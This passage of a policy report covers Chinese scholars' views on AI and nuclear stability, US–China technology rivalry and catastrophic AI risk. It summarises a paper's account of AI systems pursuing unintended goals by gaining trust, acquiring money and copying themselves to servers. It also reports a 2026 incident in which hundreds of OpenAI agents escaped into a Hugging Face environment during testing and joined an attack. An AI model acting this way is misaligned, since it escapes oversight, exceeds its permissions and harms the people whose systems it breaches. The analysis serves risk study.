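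A more practical alternative is for each government to control its own operations more strictly. Perkovich and colleagues recommend political, technical, operational, intelligence and legal review of cyber operations, and separately suggest that operations against NC3 require senior leaders' approval. Perkovich and Levite argue in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021) that neither country needs to wait for the other. Outsiders couldn't verify the reviews, but the reviews could still stop a junior unit from entering a network whose nuclear role it doesn't understand.

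### Keeping nuclear weapons off unmanned platforms

Jiang also wants to ban nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms. He would begin with disputed areas, including the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then consult other countries and eventually negotiate a treaty on autonomous delivery vehicles. The main benefit is that a drone that malfunctions or is captured would not have a nuclear weapon on board.

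Satellites and port visits could show whether a country has large unmanned aircraft or submarines, but not reliably whether a particular one carries a nuclear warhead. Inspectors would probably need access that neither military wants to give. The regional version is even harder to check, because a platform can leave a disputed area before a crisis and return during one.

Negotiators would also have to define "platform", because ordinary ballistic missiles have no crew once launched either, and neither country will give them up. I think the ban is worth having even if nobody needs the weapons it covers, since a promise is easier to make before a navy has paid for such a weapon and trained people to use it.

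### No first use

China has the longest diplomatic record on no first use, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. According to China's State Council Information Office, the country keeps this promise at all times and in all circumstances. China proposed a treaty on mutual no first use to the other four recognised nuclear powers in 1994, and called again for a treaty or a political statement in 2024.

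Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see no first use as a remedy for the risks of AI in particular. A country that intends only to retaliate can wait until it is sure that an attack has happened, so it needs a simpler command system and has less reason to let software speed up its leaders' decisions. A sentence in Qi's essay also supports no first use. It appears in the version in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, but not in the one published by China-US Focus, a website on China-US relations.

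Other countries can't verify an intention, but they can look for preparations that contradict it. A force that keeps warheads away from missiles fits a no-first-use promise better than one that is ready to fire within minutes. China's white paper lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is improving. These complicate the assessment, because China could use them to launch its missiles before an incoming attack destroyed them and still claim that it did not strike first. But leaders who planned to fire on warning would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real, so the promise would no longer relieve the time pressure.

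Sceptics also point to China's growing arsenal. The white paper is the first statement of Chinese nuclear policy since the rapid expansion became public, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”*. The government says it keeps its forces at the minimum needed for national security, but that minimum can rise when American missile defences or sensors improve. The white paper treats openness about intentions as more useful than openness about numbers. In *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) warns that the document may disappoint readers who hoped for more detail on the arsenal.

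The United States has another reason to hesitate. It has promised to defend allies near China and may want an enemy to fear a nuclear response to a conventional invasion. A Chinese scholar would answer that this same fear makes a crisis dangerous.

I think a more serious weakness is that Jiang assumes deterrence will keep working as long as second-strike capability is reliable, when better detection threatens that capability. In the invented example, a government with 64 surviving launchers can easily keep a promise to wait, but one with 14 might not dare to. A no-first-use policy helps against false alarms and hurried decisions, but it doesn't make missiles harder to find.

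### Fail-safe reviews

In a nuclear fail-safe review, a country examines its own weapons and command systems for ways an accident, a false warning or an unauthorised person could cause a launch. Jiang recommends that each country do this by itself and share whatever it can discuss openly. For AI, he suggests testing, more transparent algorithms, shutdown switches and backup systems that work in parallel so that one failure doesn't disable everything.

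When a government publishes a summary of a completed review, foreigners cannot check it against the classified findings, and a sceptic would expect the ministry to leave out the worst of them to avoid embarrassment. Secrecy also limits the reviewers. Perkovich and colleagues report that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems mix old and new components, and that the officials responsible for them rarely work closely with those who conduct cyber operations. A review team without access to both groups could miss the most dangerous connections.

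I would still start with this proposal, because a country that reviews its own systems honestly benefits even if its rival does nothing. The white paper states that China has strict laws and reliable technical means to prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch. It does not describe how they are tested, and its section on military AI does not mention nuclear command.

The proposals that need an agreement also depend on politics. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, reports that Chinese officials are saying increasingly clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they take up nuclear issues. Jiang wants both countries to resume talks on strategic stability as soon as possible. He concedes that his measures fall far short of verifiable assurances, but thinks that doing nothing would be worse. He also proposes joint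 films and television programmes about AI and nuclear weapons, because he believes China has produced few of its own on nuclear themes.

### Open sources and the missing Chinese forces

All of this research relies on open sources, and Perkovich and colleagues deliberately left out classified details of NC3 and cyber weapons. Jiang acknowledges that unclassified analysis of how AI affects space, cyber and nuclear systems is still insufficient, and that scholars have limited knowledge of how much militaries already use AI. The mechanisms he and Qi describe are plausible, but without that knowledge nobody can say how likely they are.

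This research gives less detail about China's military than about that of the United States. Qi describes the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, including the stages at which senior officials review them. For China, he cites diplomatic positions and Xi Jinping's goal of a basically modernised army by 2035. Jiang identifies American satellites, missile defences and cyber operations as sources of danger, but doesn't discuss Chinese ones in a comparable way. Foreign readers can therefore learn a great deal about Chinese scholars' fears of the United States, but very little about the threats China might pose to American forces.

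Government publications do not fill the gap. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that the 2025 white paper has a chapter on emerging fields, which the 1995 and 2005 white papers lacked. The 2025 paper's pages on military AI call for human control and human responsibility, and say that China will develop its "military intelligence" to meet its security needs, but they do not identify any system in service.

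Universities take part in this military effort as well as study it. In June 2018, five months before CISS opened, Tsinghua's vice president You Zheng published an article committing the university to military–civil fusion, the national policy of using civilian research and industry to strengthen the armed forces. CNAS's *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) includes a translated extract. You Zheng wrote that a Tsinghua team led by Zhang Bo, a pioneer of AI in China, had taken on a project on humans and machines fighting together, with more than 100 million yuan in funding from a science commission under China's top military body.

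The article, now eight years old, shows that Tsinghua's leaders regarded military AI as part of the university's duty to the state. It doesn't show that CISS scholars took part in military AI work or knew its results. A CISS scholar who wanted to write critically about Chinese military AI might have to begin with the work of colleagues on the same campus.

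## Research on US–China competition in AI

On 30 January 2022, Peking University's IISS published a comparison of Chinese and American technology that was unusually frank about China's weaknesses. Wang Jisi, then the institute's president, led the study. Within a week, the study had disappeared from the institute's website and WeChat account. Chinese scholars have continued to write about the rivalry, often with more confidence. They disagree about how far behind China is, what American export controls have achieved, and whether China should try to build the best models or use AI as widely as possible.

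### The withdrawn report

The text was about 7,600 Chinese characters long and was a shortened interim version of a longer study. Normile (2022) reported in the Science article *A Beijing think tank offered a frank review of China’s technological weaknesses* that Wang's team compared the two countries in information technology, AI and aerospace, and looked at citations, patents, research spending and the movement of researchers. The published version had no supporting data, so outsiders could not check how the team had reached its conclusions.

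The team found that the quantity of China's scientific work had grown faster than its quality. Chinese researchers published about as many papers as Americans but far fewer highly cited ones. China applied for more patents, but they were of lower quality and led to products less often.

In information technology, the United States was clearly ahead in chips and operating systems, and China was strong in mobile networks. In AI, the United States led in chips and algorithms, and China did well in facial recognition, speech recognition and computer vision. In aerospace, the team wrote, the United States was "absolutely leading". Overall, China was behind in most fields, level in a few and ahead in very few.

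The figures on talent were just as discouraging. According to Asia Times, the team found that 34% of China's top AI students had stayed in the country and 56% had moved to the United States. Of the Chinese students who studied AI in the United States, 88% stayed there and 10% returned to China.

The team's most sensitive conclusion was about decoupling, or cutting the two countries' links in trade, research and technology. The team thought that both countries would suffer but that "China's losses may be greater at present". In *Tech war*, Lo quotes the reasoning. The researchers expected Washington to leave only low-tech or low-value industries connected, and to isolate China through an alliance of technologically advanced democracies. They recommended more academic exchange, more research spending and greater efforts to keep talented people.

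The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?* praised the report but suggested it might overstate China's weaknesses. It also criticised the team for neglecting global supply chains, markets and legal protection for inventions. These omissions matter for a forecast about decoupling because the damage depends on which suppliers a company can replace and how quickly.

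### What is known about the removal

Asia Times dates the removal to Thursday 3 February, after media in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States covered the report over the previous two days. On Friday, WeChat users found a notice that the text had been "deleted by the author", according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. The China Project wrote that the paper was online for less than a day, but based on the other dates, it was online for about four days. ThePrint reports that the US-China Perception Monitor later made a copy available.

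The institute gave no reason, and neither it nor Wang replied to *Science*. The WeChat notice suggests that someone with access to the institute's account deleted the text, but it does not show whether an official asked for this.

All explanations of why the report was removed are inferences. Denis Simon, an expert on Chinese science policy at Duke University, told Normile that the reason was probably political, since a Peking University report ought not to call China vulnerable. The China Project suspected that leaders disliked the open question of whether China could find its own technological path without the United States as a guide. The timing was also awkward, because Washington was reviewing China's record under a 2020 trade deal and Taiwanese media were citing the report widely on the day the Winter Olympics opened in Beijing. Foreign coverage is a plausible trigger because the removal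 followed it so closely, but the order of events within a single week is weak evidence.

A later essay by Wang Jisi, *The Coming Technology Picture* (January 2023), narrows the possibilities a little. It compared the same three fields and gave almost the same ranking, with China behind in most areas and ahead in extremely few, but it did not include the claim that China would lose more from decoupling. The essay appeared in English on China-US Focus, and a Peking University website reposted it.

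Wang could therefore still say publicly that China was behind, at least to foreign readers. This suggests that the sentence about losses, or the headlines it produced, more likely caused the removal than the ranking did. Alternatively, the authorities may allow more to be said in English than in Chinese.

### Lu Chuanying's two paths

In the 2026 CISS collection by Xiao and colleagues, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University compares how the United States and China pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can learn, reason and adapt across many fields. He does not address which country is ahead.

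He calls the American path "model-centric". A few large companies concentrate computing power, data and money on building better models, while the government plans, funds basic research and regulates safety. His examples include the Stargate data-centre initiative and the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which brings frontier models into national research on energy, materials and climate. He thinks the United States expects its lead in models to let it also set global standards.

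Lu describes the Chinese path as one of "general-purpose infrastructure". The state builds computing networks and data systems, opens up places where companies can apply AI, and coordinates government departments. In this account, AGI is a capability to spread through the economy, and no single technical approach has to succeed. Lu says China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, and he traces the path through industrial policies, the latest being a January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing.

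| Path | Strengths, according to Lu | Risks, according to Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric (United States) | Quick breakthroughs, efficient innovation, global influence | Lock-in to one technical approach; concentration of computing power and data; little room to adjust if progress stalls |
| General-purpose infrastructure (China) | Stability, control, lower overall risk | Rising coordination costs; unpredictable timing of breakthroughs |

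Lock-in is a risk because a company that has spent its money on data centres for one type of model cannot cheaply switch to another if that type stops improving. Lu notes that leading researchers, such as Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, disagree about whether large models can lead to AGI.

Lu's claim that the Chinese path is easier to control is less convincing. Officials may find a fault in a model harder to correct once thousands of factories and public offices depend on it. He also compares policies more than results. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek build general-purpose models too, so the two paths describe government priorities more accurately than company behaviour.

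### Cai Cuihong on technology and power

In 2025, Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies and deputy director of CGAIG, and Wang Biye, a master's student, published an article in a Chinese strategic studies journal on what they call the "warfare-isation" of American technology policy. They argue that new technology shifts the balance of productive power, which comes from industry and supply chains; coercive power, which comes from military strength; and normative power, which comes from setting technical standards and rules. In their view, the United States attacks Chinese technology because it fears losing all three.

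They borrow four strategies from the study of war:

- attrition, which wears down China's resources through limits on investment, visas and joint research;
- punishment, which closes markets to Chinese companies;
- denial, which uses export controls to withhold the technology Chinese companies need;
- risk, which threatens China with a wider blockade by allied countries.

The classification is useful because the measures work differently. A ban on buying Huawei equipment takes away its customers, while a ban on selling chips to Huawei takes away its components, and a company may survive one but not the other. The comparison with war is less helpful for explaining American motives. Cai and Wang Biye mostly treat Washington's security concerns as a cover for protecting its dominance, although they themselves describe China's rapid progress in military technology.

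They cite 1.677 million Chinese patent applications in 2023, compared with 598,000 American ones, to show that the gap is closing, but Wang Jisi's team had warned that such counts hide differences in quality. They also give a net inflow of 4.437 million researchers to the United States in 2018, which is far too many for one year and looks like a mistake in the units.

Cai was more measured when she spoke to Wu (2026), in *AI and New Geopolitics*. She said that the United States pushes the limits of frontier models, while China excels at spreading technology across a huge market. She also described chips and energy as chokepoints, which let whoever controls them put pressure on everyone else in the supply chain. Her figures for China's strength, such as its 4.8 million 5G base stations, show that the state can build infrastructure quickly, but not how much useful work AI does on it.

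### Peking University and the Shanghai journal

In an August 2025 essay for China-US Focus, written with Zhang Xueyu, Wang Dong, executive director of iGCU at Peking University, presented China as steering AI towards balanced, secure and inclusive development that also benefits other countries. Figures on chips or models can neither confirm nor refute this claim, because it concerns China's purpose. Li Yan and Fan Xiaoying, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, had addressed the rivalry more directly on the same site in June. They argued that American advantages were no longer secure and that what mattered was who could keep leading.

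SIIS, the Shanghai city institute, contributes partly as a publisher. Its journal has carried three relevant articles, which give an idea of how the argument has developed. They are by scholars from other institutions, so they are weak evidence of SIIS's own views.

In 2023, Qin Yubin and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan argued that President Biden's technology policy had limits, because China's neighbours could absorb only so much industry and the American-led alliance had little practical basis. They wanted China to combine self-strengthening with openness. In an article on American policy from the first Trump term to the second (*从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0*), Zhu and Ling (2025) expected technology to remain central to the competition. But they thought Washington could not keep up its present policy for long, partly because its allies had too little motivation to help.

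By 2026 the tone was more assured. Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping (2026), in *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹*, described a comprehensive, long-term strategic stalemate and credited China with historic achievements in handling the United States. Both work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Their paper covers the whole US–China relationship, so "stalemate" is not an assessment of AI in particular.

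### Di Dongsheng's counterattack

Di Dongsheng, deputy dean of the School of International Studies at Renmin University in Beijing, is the most combative of these scholars. In *China's AI Strategy* (September 2025), he mocked the American search for AGI as a quest for immortality and compared Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who improves mines, ports and hospitals one job at a time.

He expects the more than six billion people who live outside both countries to decide the contest. He argues that whichever side gains their data and payments will improve its systems faster, so China should use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to spread its AI abroad. He calls for a "land-grabbing" mentality and accepts losses if necessary. The exports he lists range from household robots to military systems.

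Di praises Chinese companies for seeking profit from the outset, but his plan asks the state to help them sell at a loss. He also wants them to release their models as open source, so that anyone can download and run them for free. A foreign hospital that runs a Chinese model on its own computers need not send any data or money to China. Cars, robots and online services could bring China both, but foreign governments might then worry about depending on Beijing, much as Chinese scholars worry about depending on American chips.

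Di also credits the Chinese with an inborn ethnic talent for algorithms. His evidence is photographs of mathematics competition winners and AI research teams.

### Is China behind?

Even Di thought in 2025 the balance slightly favoured the United States. He conceded that China was weaker in computing power and that the loss of its best mathematicians and AI researchers to America could decide the contest. He expected the United States to have fewer but better specialists. Wang Jisi had seen larger gaps, but in 2023 he already thought open-source software had left no generational difference between the two countries' models and algorithms. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the gap is and how long it will last.

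Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the view that China remains behind in the most advanced technologies. CMacroDev's *The Multiple Frontlines of the U.S.-China Technological Rivalry* (2026) puts the United States ahead in advanced chips and frontier AI, and China ahead in large-scale implementation and control of critical supply chains. *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, finds China well behind the West in several critical technologies.

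The withdrawn report's conclusion about aerospace also still holds. According to Manufacturing USA's *Tech Edge*, China made progress in AI during 2025 despite its chip shortage but still could not produce a certified jet engine.

The report's assessment of AI is more out of date, mainly because the field has changed. The report came out ten months before ChatGPT, and the Chinese strengths it listed were in systems that recognise faces, voices and images. Most of the current rivalry is over general-purpose models, so the 2022 ranking doesn't show which country leads in them now.

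### Do export controls work?

The United States restricts exports through several lists of foreign companies and through licences for particular technologies. Officials can also revoke licences, as they did in 2024 with those that allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to Huawei. Cai and Wang Biye explain that these rules were first meant to protect America's military advantage and stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but now also cover much civilian technology.

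They say openly that American restrictions cut Huawei's supply chain, pushed it from second place in world smartphone sales to outside the top five, and severely damaged China's high-end manufacturing. The share of Huawei's revenue from abroad fell from 41% to 33% over about five years, though market bans contributed to this as well as export controls.

Di draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that badly designed sanctions led China to build its own chip supply chain, and predicts a Chinese counterattack in chips within five years. His main evidence of a stalemate is that China officially rejected the weakened chips that Nvidia, the American chip designer, had made for the Chinese market. The rejection could reflect confidence in domestic chips or distrust of American ones. It could also mean that Chinese manufacturers still needed protection, since buyers would need little official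 encouragement to choose domestic chips that were as good and as cheap.

Eric Harwit of the University of Hawaii, also writing for China-US Focus in August 2025, found some truth in both accounts. China dominated older types of chips, and companies such as Huawei were quickly developing alternatives to American AI chips, but China still depended on the American ones. The controls can do great harm to Chinese industry now and still lead to a stronger one later. Whether they work depends on how long they delay China and how the United States uses that time, and neither Cai nor Di estimates this.

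Other scholars doubt that Washington can keep its allies and domestic supporters united. In *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, published in translation by the Washington think tank CSIS, two Chinese economists point to disputes with allies, the interests of American companies and partisan quarrels over China policy. They advise Beijing to improve relations with America's partners as well as invest in science. This argument is more modest than Di's and probably safer, since it does not depend on Chinese chips catching up by a particular date.

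### Models or diffusion?

Diffusion means getting AI into general use across an economy. Di clearly favours it, and Cai thinks the countries are competing over which can best integrate AI into society. Lu treats both diffusion and a race to AGI as rational responses to uncertainty and declines to rank them. Wang Dong's language about inclusive development also fits diffusion better than a race to AGI.

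The case for diffusion is that it earns money and raises productivity with existing models, and protects China if the largest models stop improving. Di thinks the largest models may approach superhuman ability without reaching it, and expects an American investment bubble to burst between 2026 and 2030. Some of his evidence dates quickly. His examples of companies that found AI slower than human programmers are a poor guide to the coding systems of late 2026.

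Relying on diffusion is also risky. If AI systems learn to improve themselves, as the Americans Di describes expect, a small lead in models could grow too large for any number of smart factories to offset. Di mentions this possibility mainly to ridicule it. Lu raises the same problem more calmly, warning of unpredictable breakthroughs.

A shortage of the best chips also limits China's choice of strategy and gives it a good reason to praise diffusion, the wide adoption of AI, which seems to need fewer of them. But export controls can slow diffusion too, because answering hundreds of millions of users takes a great deal of computing power. China's most sensible policy is probably to spread AI widely while keeping a few companies close to the frontier, because factories and hospitals will eventually want better models than they have today. China already seems to be doing roughly this, judging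 by DeepSeek and its competitors.

### Reading confident work after 2022

The removal gives readers a reason to discount some of the later confidence. Suppose that 20 scholars study decoupling, and half of them think China would lose more. If eight of those ten keep quiet after seeing what happened to Wang's report, readers find ten optimists and two pessimists, and may conclude that Chinese experts are overwhelmingly confident. No optimist needs to have lied. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many scholars the removal discouraged.)

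China's position in AI did improve after 2022, so some of the optimists' new confidence is reasonable. Public discussion of weakness continued after the removal. Three years later, Cai and Wang Biye could still describe serious damage to Chinese industry in a domestic journal.

This may have been easier because they blame the harm on American hostility, and Di follows his admission about lost talent with a plan for winning. Wang's team had found that China's losses were larger than America's, which could sound like an argument for compromise with Washington.

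Admissions of weakness deserve more weight than predictions of victory because they are riskier to publish. Cai's account of the damage to high-end manufacturing is better evidence about export controls than Di's prediction of a five-year counterattack. But her account also supports a complaint against the United States, so it is worth checking against company results. If few Chinese scholars now write that decoupling would hurt China more than the United States, the reason is harder to judge. They may have changed their minds, or they may have learned from Wang's experience to put that view in a memo instead of publishing it.

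## How these scholars assess catastrophic AI risk

Warnings about catastrophic AI risk are probably safer to publish in China than Wang Jisi's findings on decoupling were, because the warnings apply to every country and Xi Jinping has given one himself. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation is in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American group that warns about superintelligence. Chinese scholars still disagree about how close the danger is and whether the Americans who warn of it have other motives.

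### From computer scientists to policy scholars

Singer and colleagues trace Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risk to a small group of computer scientists in the late 2010s. They think two events in 2023 helped make the risk a respectable policy question in China: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which Chinese experts attended, and an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organised by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Zeng Yi, who had drafted the Beijing principles, signed that statement and an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments.

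Scholars of governance and international relations mostly took up the subject later than computer scientists. Xue Lan and Xiao Qian rely on others to test, for example, whether a model deceives its users, and they analyze how companies, ministries and foreign governments might react to the findings. Many of the starkest Chinese warnings that circulate abroad come from computer scientists. In MIRI's collection, for example, the warnings about superhuman AI are by Zeng and by Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, although Xiao also wrote of "existential risks" in April 2025.

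By then, officials were at least partly listening. Sheehan (2024) found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to technological progress and competition between states.

### The Science paper

Xue's best-known statement on catastrophic AI risk is a paper he co-signed with computer scientists. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in Science on 20 May 2024, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Xue was one of four authors, out of 25, who worked at Chinese universities. The others were Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both computer scientists at Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law. The paper doesn't record which parts Xue wrote.

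The authors began by noting that, each year, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training methods were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates imply that the effective computing power behind the largest models would grow about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5), provided that all the extra money bought computing. The authors did not claim to know when AI would outperform people across many critical fields, but they wanted governments to take seriously that it could happen this decade or next.

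They then described how people could lose control of an AI system. Developers train a system with a reward that only approximates what they want and data that leaves out some situations, so the system may learn a goal nobody intended. If it can also plan, hack and persuade, it could pursue that goal by winning people's trust, acquiring money or copying itself to servers around the world. People might then fail to stop it.

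People could also lose control of AI even if no AI system schemes against them. A company or an army that pays people to check every AI decision may lose to a rival that doesn't. Each therefore hands over a little more control, until AI systems hold important roles in society that are very difficult to take back. This part of the argument is about competition and institutions, which Xue and Gao Qiqi know better than they know machine learning.

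The paper calls for large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By its figures, only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Within weeks, at a forum in Shanghai in July 2024, Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported the one-third share, while Zhang Ya-Qin, who had signed the paper, suggested 10%. Concordia AI (2024), which hosted the forum, reports that Xue also called for more investment in safety research, but gives no figure from him.

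Bengio and colleagues wanted developers of frontier models to carry the burden of proof by making a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their systems would stay within acceptable risk. Tests alone would not be enough, because they can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out. Stricter rules would take effect automatically once AI reached certain capabilities, and governments would have to be ready to license the most capable systems or halt their development.

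These demands are much tougher than Xue's agile governance. The automatic trigger could reconcile the two, since the rules would stay light until a model became dangerous. But officials would have to choose the trigger and accurately measure whether a model had reached it, using the same imperfect tests.

### Safety as a global public good

In July 2024 Xue led the drafting of a report that treats AI safety as a global public good. Economists use "public good" for something that many people can use at once and that nobody can easily withhold from others. Markets and governments tend to provide too little of such goods. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs 10 units to develop and is worth 4 units to each of five countries. The countries together would gain 20, but none would pay for it alone, because each would spend 10 to gain 4. (The numbers are invented.)

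This gives a government a reason to cooperate with a rival. If Chinese researchers publish the method, an American company can use it without leaving less for anyone in China, and the company's safer model makes people in China safer too. The idea also suits Chinese politics, where "global public goods" is already a familiar phrase. A People's Daily journalist who interviewed Xue in 2026 used the phrase to praise China's role in AI governance.

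Not everything that makes AI safer is a public good in this sense, and sharing some of it could do harm. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), by Zhao Jing of Tsinghua, Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and foreign colleagues, identifies a tension between sharing advances in safety and limiting the spread of capabilities with military or security uses. For instance, a technique for finding a model's weaknesses can help its owner fix them or an intruder exploit them. The paper also raises the concern that safety requirements might hold back the use of AI against poverty. It recommends research rather than particular policies, and notes that its many authors do not all agree with every point.

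Computer scientists use the same term but start from a more alarming premise. In September 2024, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and others met in Venice and declared that misuse of AI or loss of control over it could be catastrophic for all humanity. They added that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* (2024).

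### Xue Lan's three classes of risk

Xue gave his view most clearly in the People's Daily interview, which Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy, published in English. He divides AI risk into misuse, loss of control and systemic effects on society, and considers loss of control the most worrying. He said, without naming any incident, that misuse and loss of control have already begun to appear, whereas systemic effects are only starting because society has not yet adopted AI on a really large scale.

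These classes group risks by cause, not severity, so misuse covers both a faked voice on the telephone and an engineered pathogen. I-AIIG's draft report *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, on global AI governance and China's approach to it, also separates risks to human survival from ordinary risks. A ministry would need both classifications to decide which risks to deal with first. The report, which drew on expert meetings at Tsinghua and elsewhere, expected no quick agreement on what "safe and trustworthy" AI means.

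Xue also told the newspaper that advance preparation was essential and that past experience would not solve the new problems. Earlier technologies gave society decades to adapt, he said, but a new one can now arrive "like a tsunami". These remarks partly answer the objection that under agile governance regulators learn too late from irreversible harm, but they also weaken his case for learning by doing.

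Near the end of the interview, Xue said that AI might build better AI without any human engineers, and that nobody could then know how capable it would become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said, but he did not explain how. When the journalist asked whether a pause in development could work, Xue described the danger but did not answer the question, so it would be a mistake to count him as a supporter of a pause.

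In December 2026, while moderating a discussion of self-improving AI at a forum in Hong Kong, Xue warned that even the developers of the most advanced systems might be unable to predict the point at which a system breaks through its limits. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays the remark from South China Morning Post reporting. If he is right, a developer that wants to avoid the dangerous stage has to stop well before it expects to get there. This supports the case for the large safety margins in the Science paper, but Xue has not yet turned it into a proposal for Chinese regulators.

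### The meeting on Capitol Hill

On 30 April 2026, Xue spoke in Washington at a public meeting on existential risks from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired. (MIRI cites a video dated 29 April.) The other speakers were Zeng Yi; Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who founded the Future of Life Institute; and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, another author of the Science paper. The Institute for AI International Governance includes a transcript of Xue's exchange with Sanders in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

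Sanders first asked whether the world had come together against the threat from AI, as it had against nuclear war and pandemics. Xue thought it had tried, but that its efforts were fragmented and not effective enough. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, governance that moves more slowly than technology, and geopolitics, which makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design safeguards together.

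When asked what China was doing, he described its laws, its agile regulation and the voluntary safety commitments of leading Chinese companies. He said light enforcement did not extend to clear dangers to the public, and conceded that the system "still has weaknesses and problems". None of the measures he described amounts to the mandatory risk assessments he had endorsed in *Science* two years earlier.

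Xue rejected the idea of a race between China and the United States, since a disruptive invention could put companies from elsewhere in front. He wanted the two countries to work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, and to help poorer countries use AI.

Xue never used the words "existential" or "extinction" in the published exchange, although the meeting was about existential risk. The only prospect he called frightening was a world in which a few countries and companies had the most powerful tools and everyone else was impoverished. Zeng was far blunter, telling the meeting that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

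Xue may have been tactful because he was a guest of an American politician, or he may think about risk more broadly than Zeng does. He used stronger words about AI self-improvement three months later, in Chinese, in the party's main newspaper.

### When a malfunction looks like an attack

Xiao Qian's main contribution is in international security. In her 2026 collection with colleagues, she argued that governments may increasingly mistake technical failures for hostile intent. She developed the point that September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026).

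In one scenario, an AI system issues a false warning, misclassifies an object or takes a cyber action that nobody ordered. The other country sees the effect but doesn't know the cause. The system is too opaque to explain quickly, the two governments distrust each other, and they have little time. One of them assumes the worst and retaliates, turning an accident into a security crisis. This scenario doesn't require superintelligence or a machine with its own goals. A fairly ordinary system could start the sequence if it were connected to something important, which is why the same worry arises for nuclear warning systems.

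Xiao supports her case for more communication with an incident from the summer of 2026, when, she writes, an OpenAI agent "reportedly escaped into a Hugging Face environment during testing". (Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models.) She adds that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agent. She concludes that autonomous agents are becoming more capable and that countries need to cooperate when AI fails.

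The incident was larger than her description suggests. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's August 2026 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also covers the case. The incident supports her argument more strongly than she claims. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. For a week, OpenAI apparently did not know that its own system had malfunctioned. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from the United States, and a sincere American denial would have been wrong.

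A week is also long enough for a telephone call, and the case caused no crisis between states. Xiao's argument is strongest when leaders have only minutes to respond, and weaker for most intrusions into company networks, because the victims can investigate before anyone retaliates.

She suggests that the two governments start by naming contact points for AI emergencies. But a government that attacked on purpose could use them to claim that the attack was a malfunction. A contact point therefore helps most if the caller can provide logs or other evidence, which companies and security services would be reluctant to share with a rival.

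Among deliberate harms, Xiao emphasizes cyber attacks and biological misuse most. AI speeds up the discovery of software vulnerabilities and lowers the skill needed for a sophisticated attack. She regards misuse by terrorists and criminals as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation between China and the United States, since neither country gains from it. Her colleague Sun Chenghao hopes the two countries will come to see each other as "co-risk bearers".

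Her proposals are more detailed on cyber risks than on biological ones. She suggests that the two governments could agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect, or draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. She calls biological misuse a logical starting point too, but proposes no measure specific to it. She also does not address a hard question for China, which is whether releasing open-weight models makes such misuse easier. She mentions American shock at how close Chinese open-weight models have come to the frontier, but treats this as a matter of rivalry. Anyone can download such a model and try to remove its safeguards, so its release could affect biological misuse more than an agreement between two governments would.

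### Scholars who rank the danger lower

Many of the doubters accept that AI could do enormous harm but dispute how urgent the danger is. Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued at the July 2024 forum that governance should separate immediate risks from uncertain future effects. She described China as a "leading follower" whose rules had to promote AI and create a reasonable system of legal responsibility.

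Her distinction makes good legal sense. A legislator can decide who pays when a chatbot defames somebody, but it is much harder to assign liability for a disaster that has never happened and that experts describe in different ways. A law written for an imagined system may also fit the real one badly. Bengio and colleagues have a partial reply. The developer of a weak system can easily show that it is safe, so people who disagree about the future can still agree to require a safety case.

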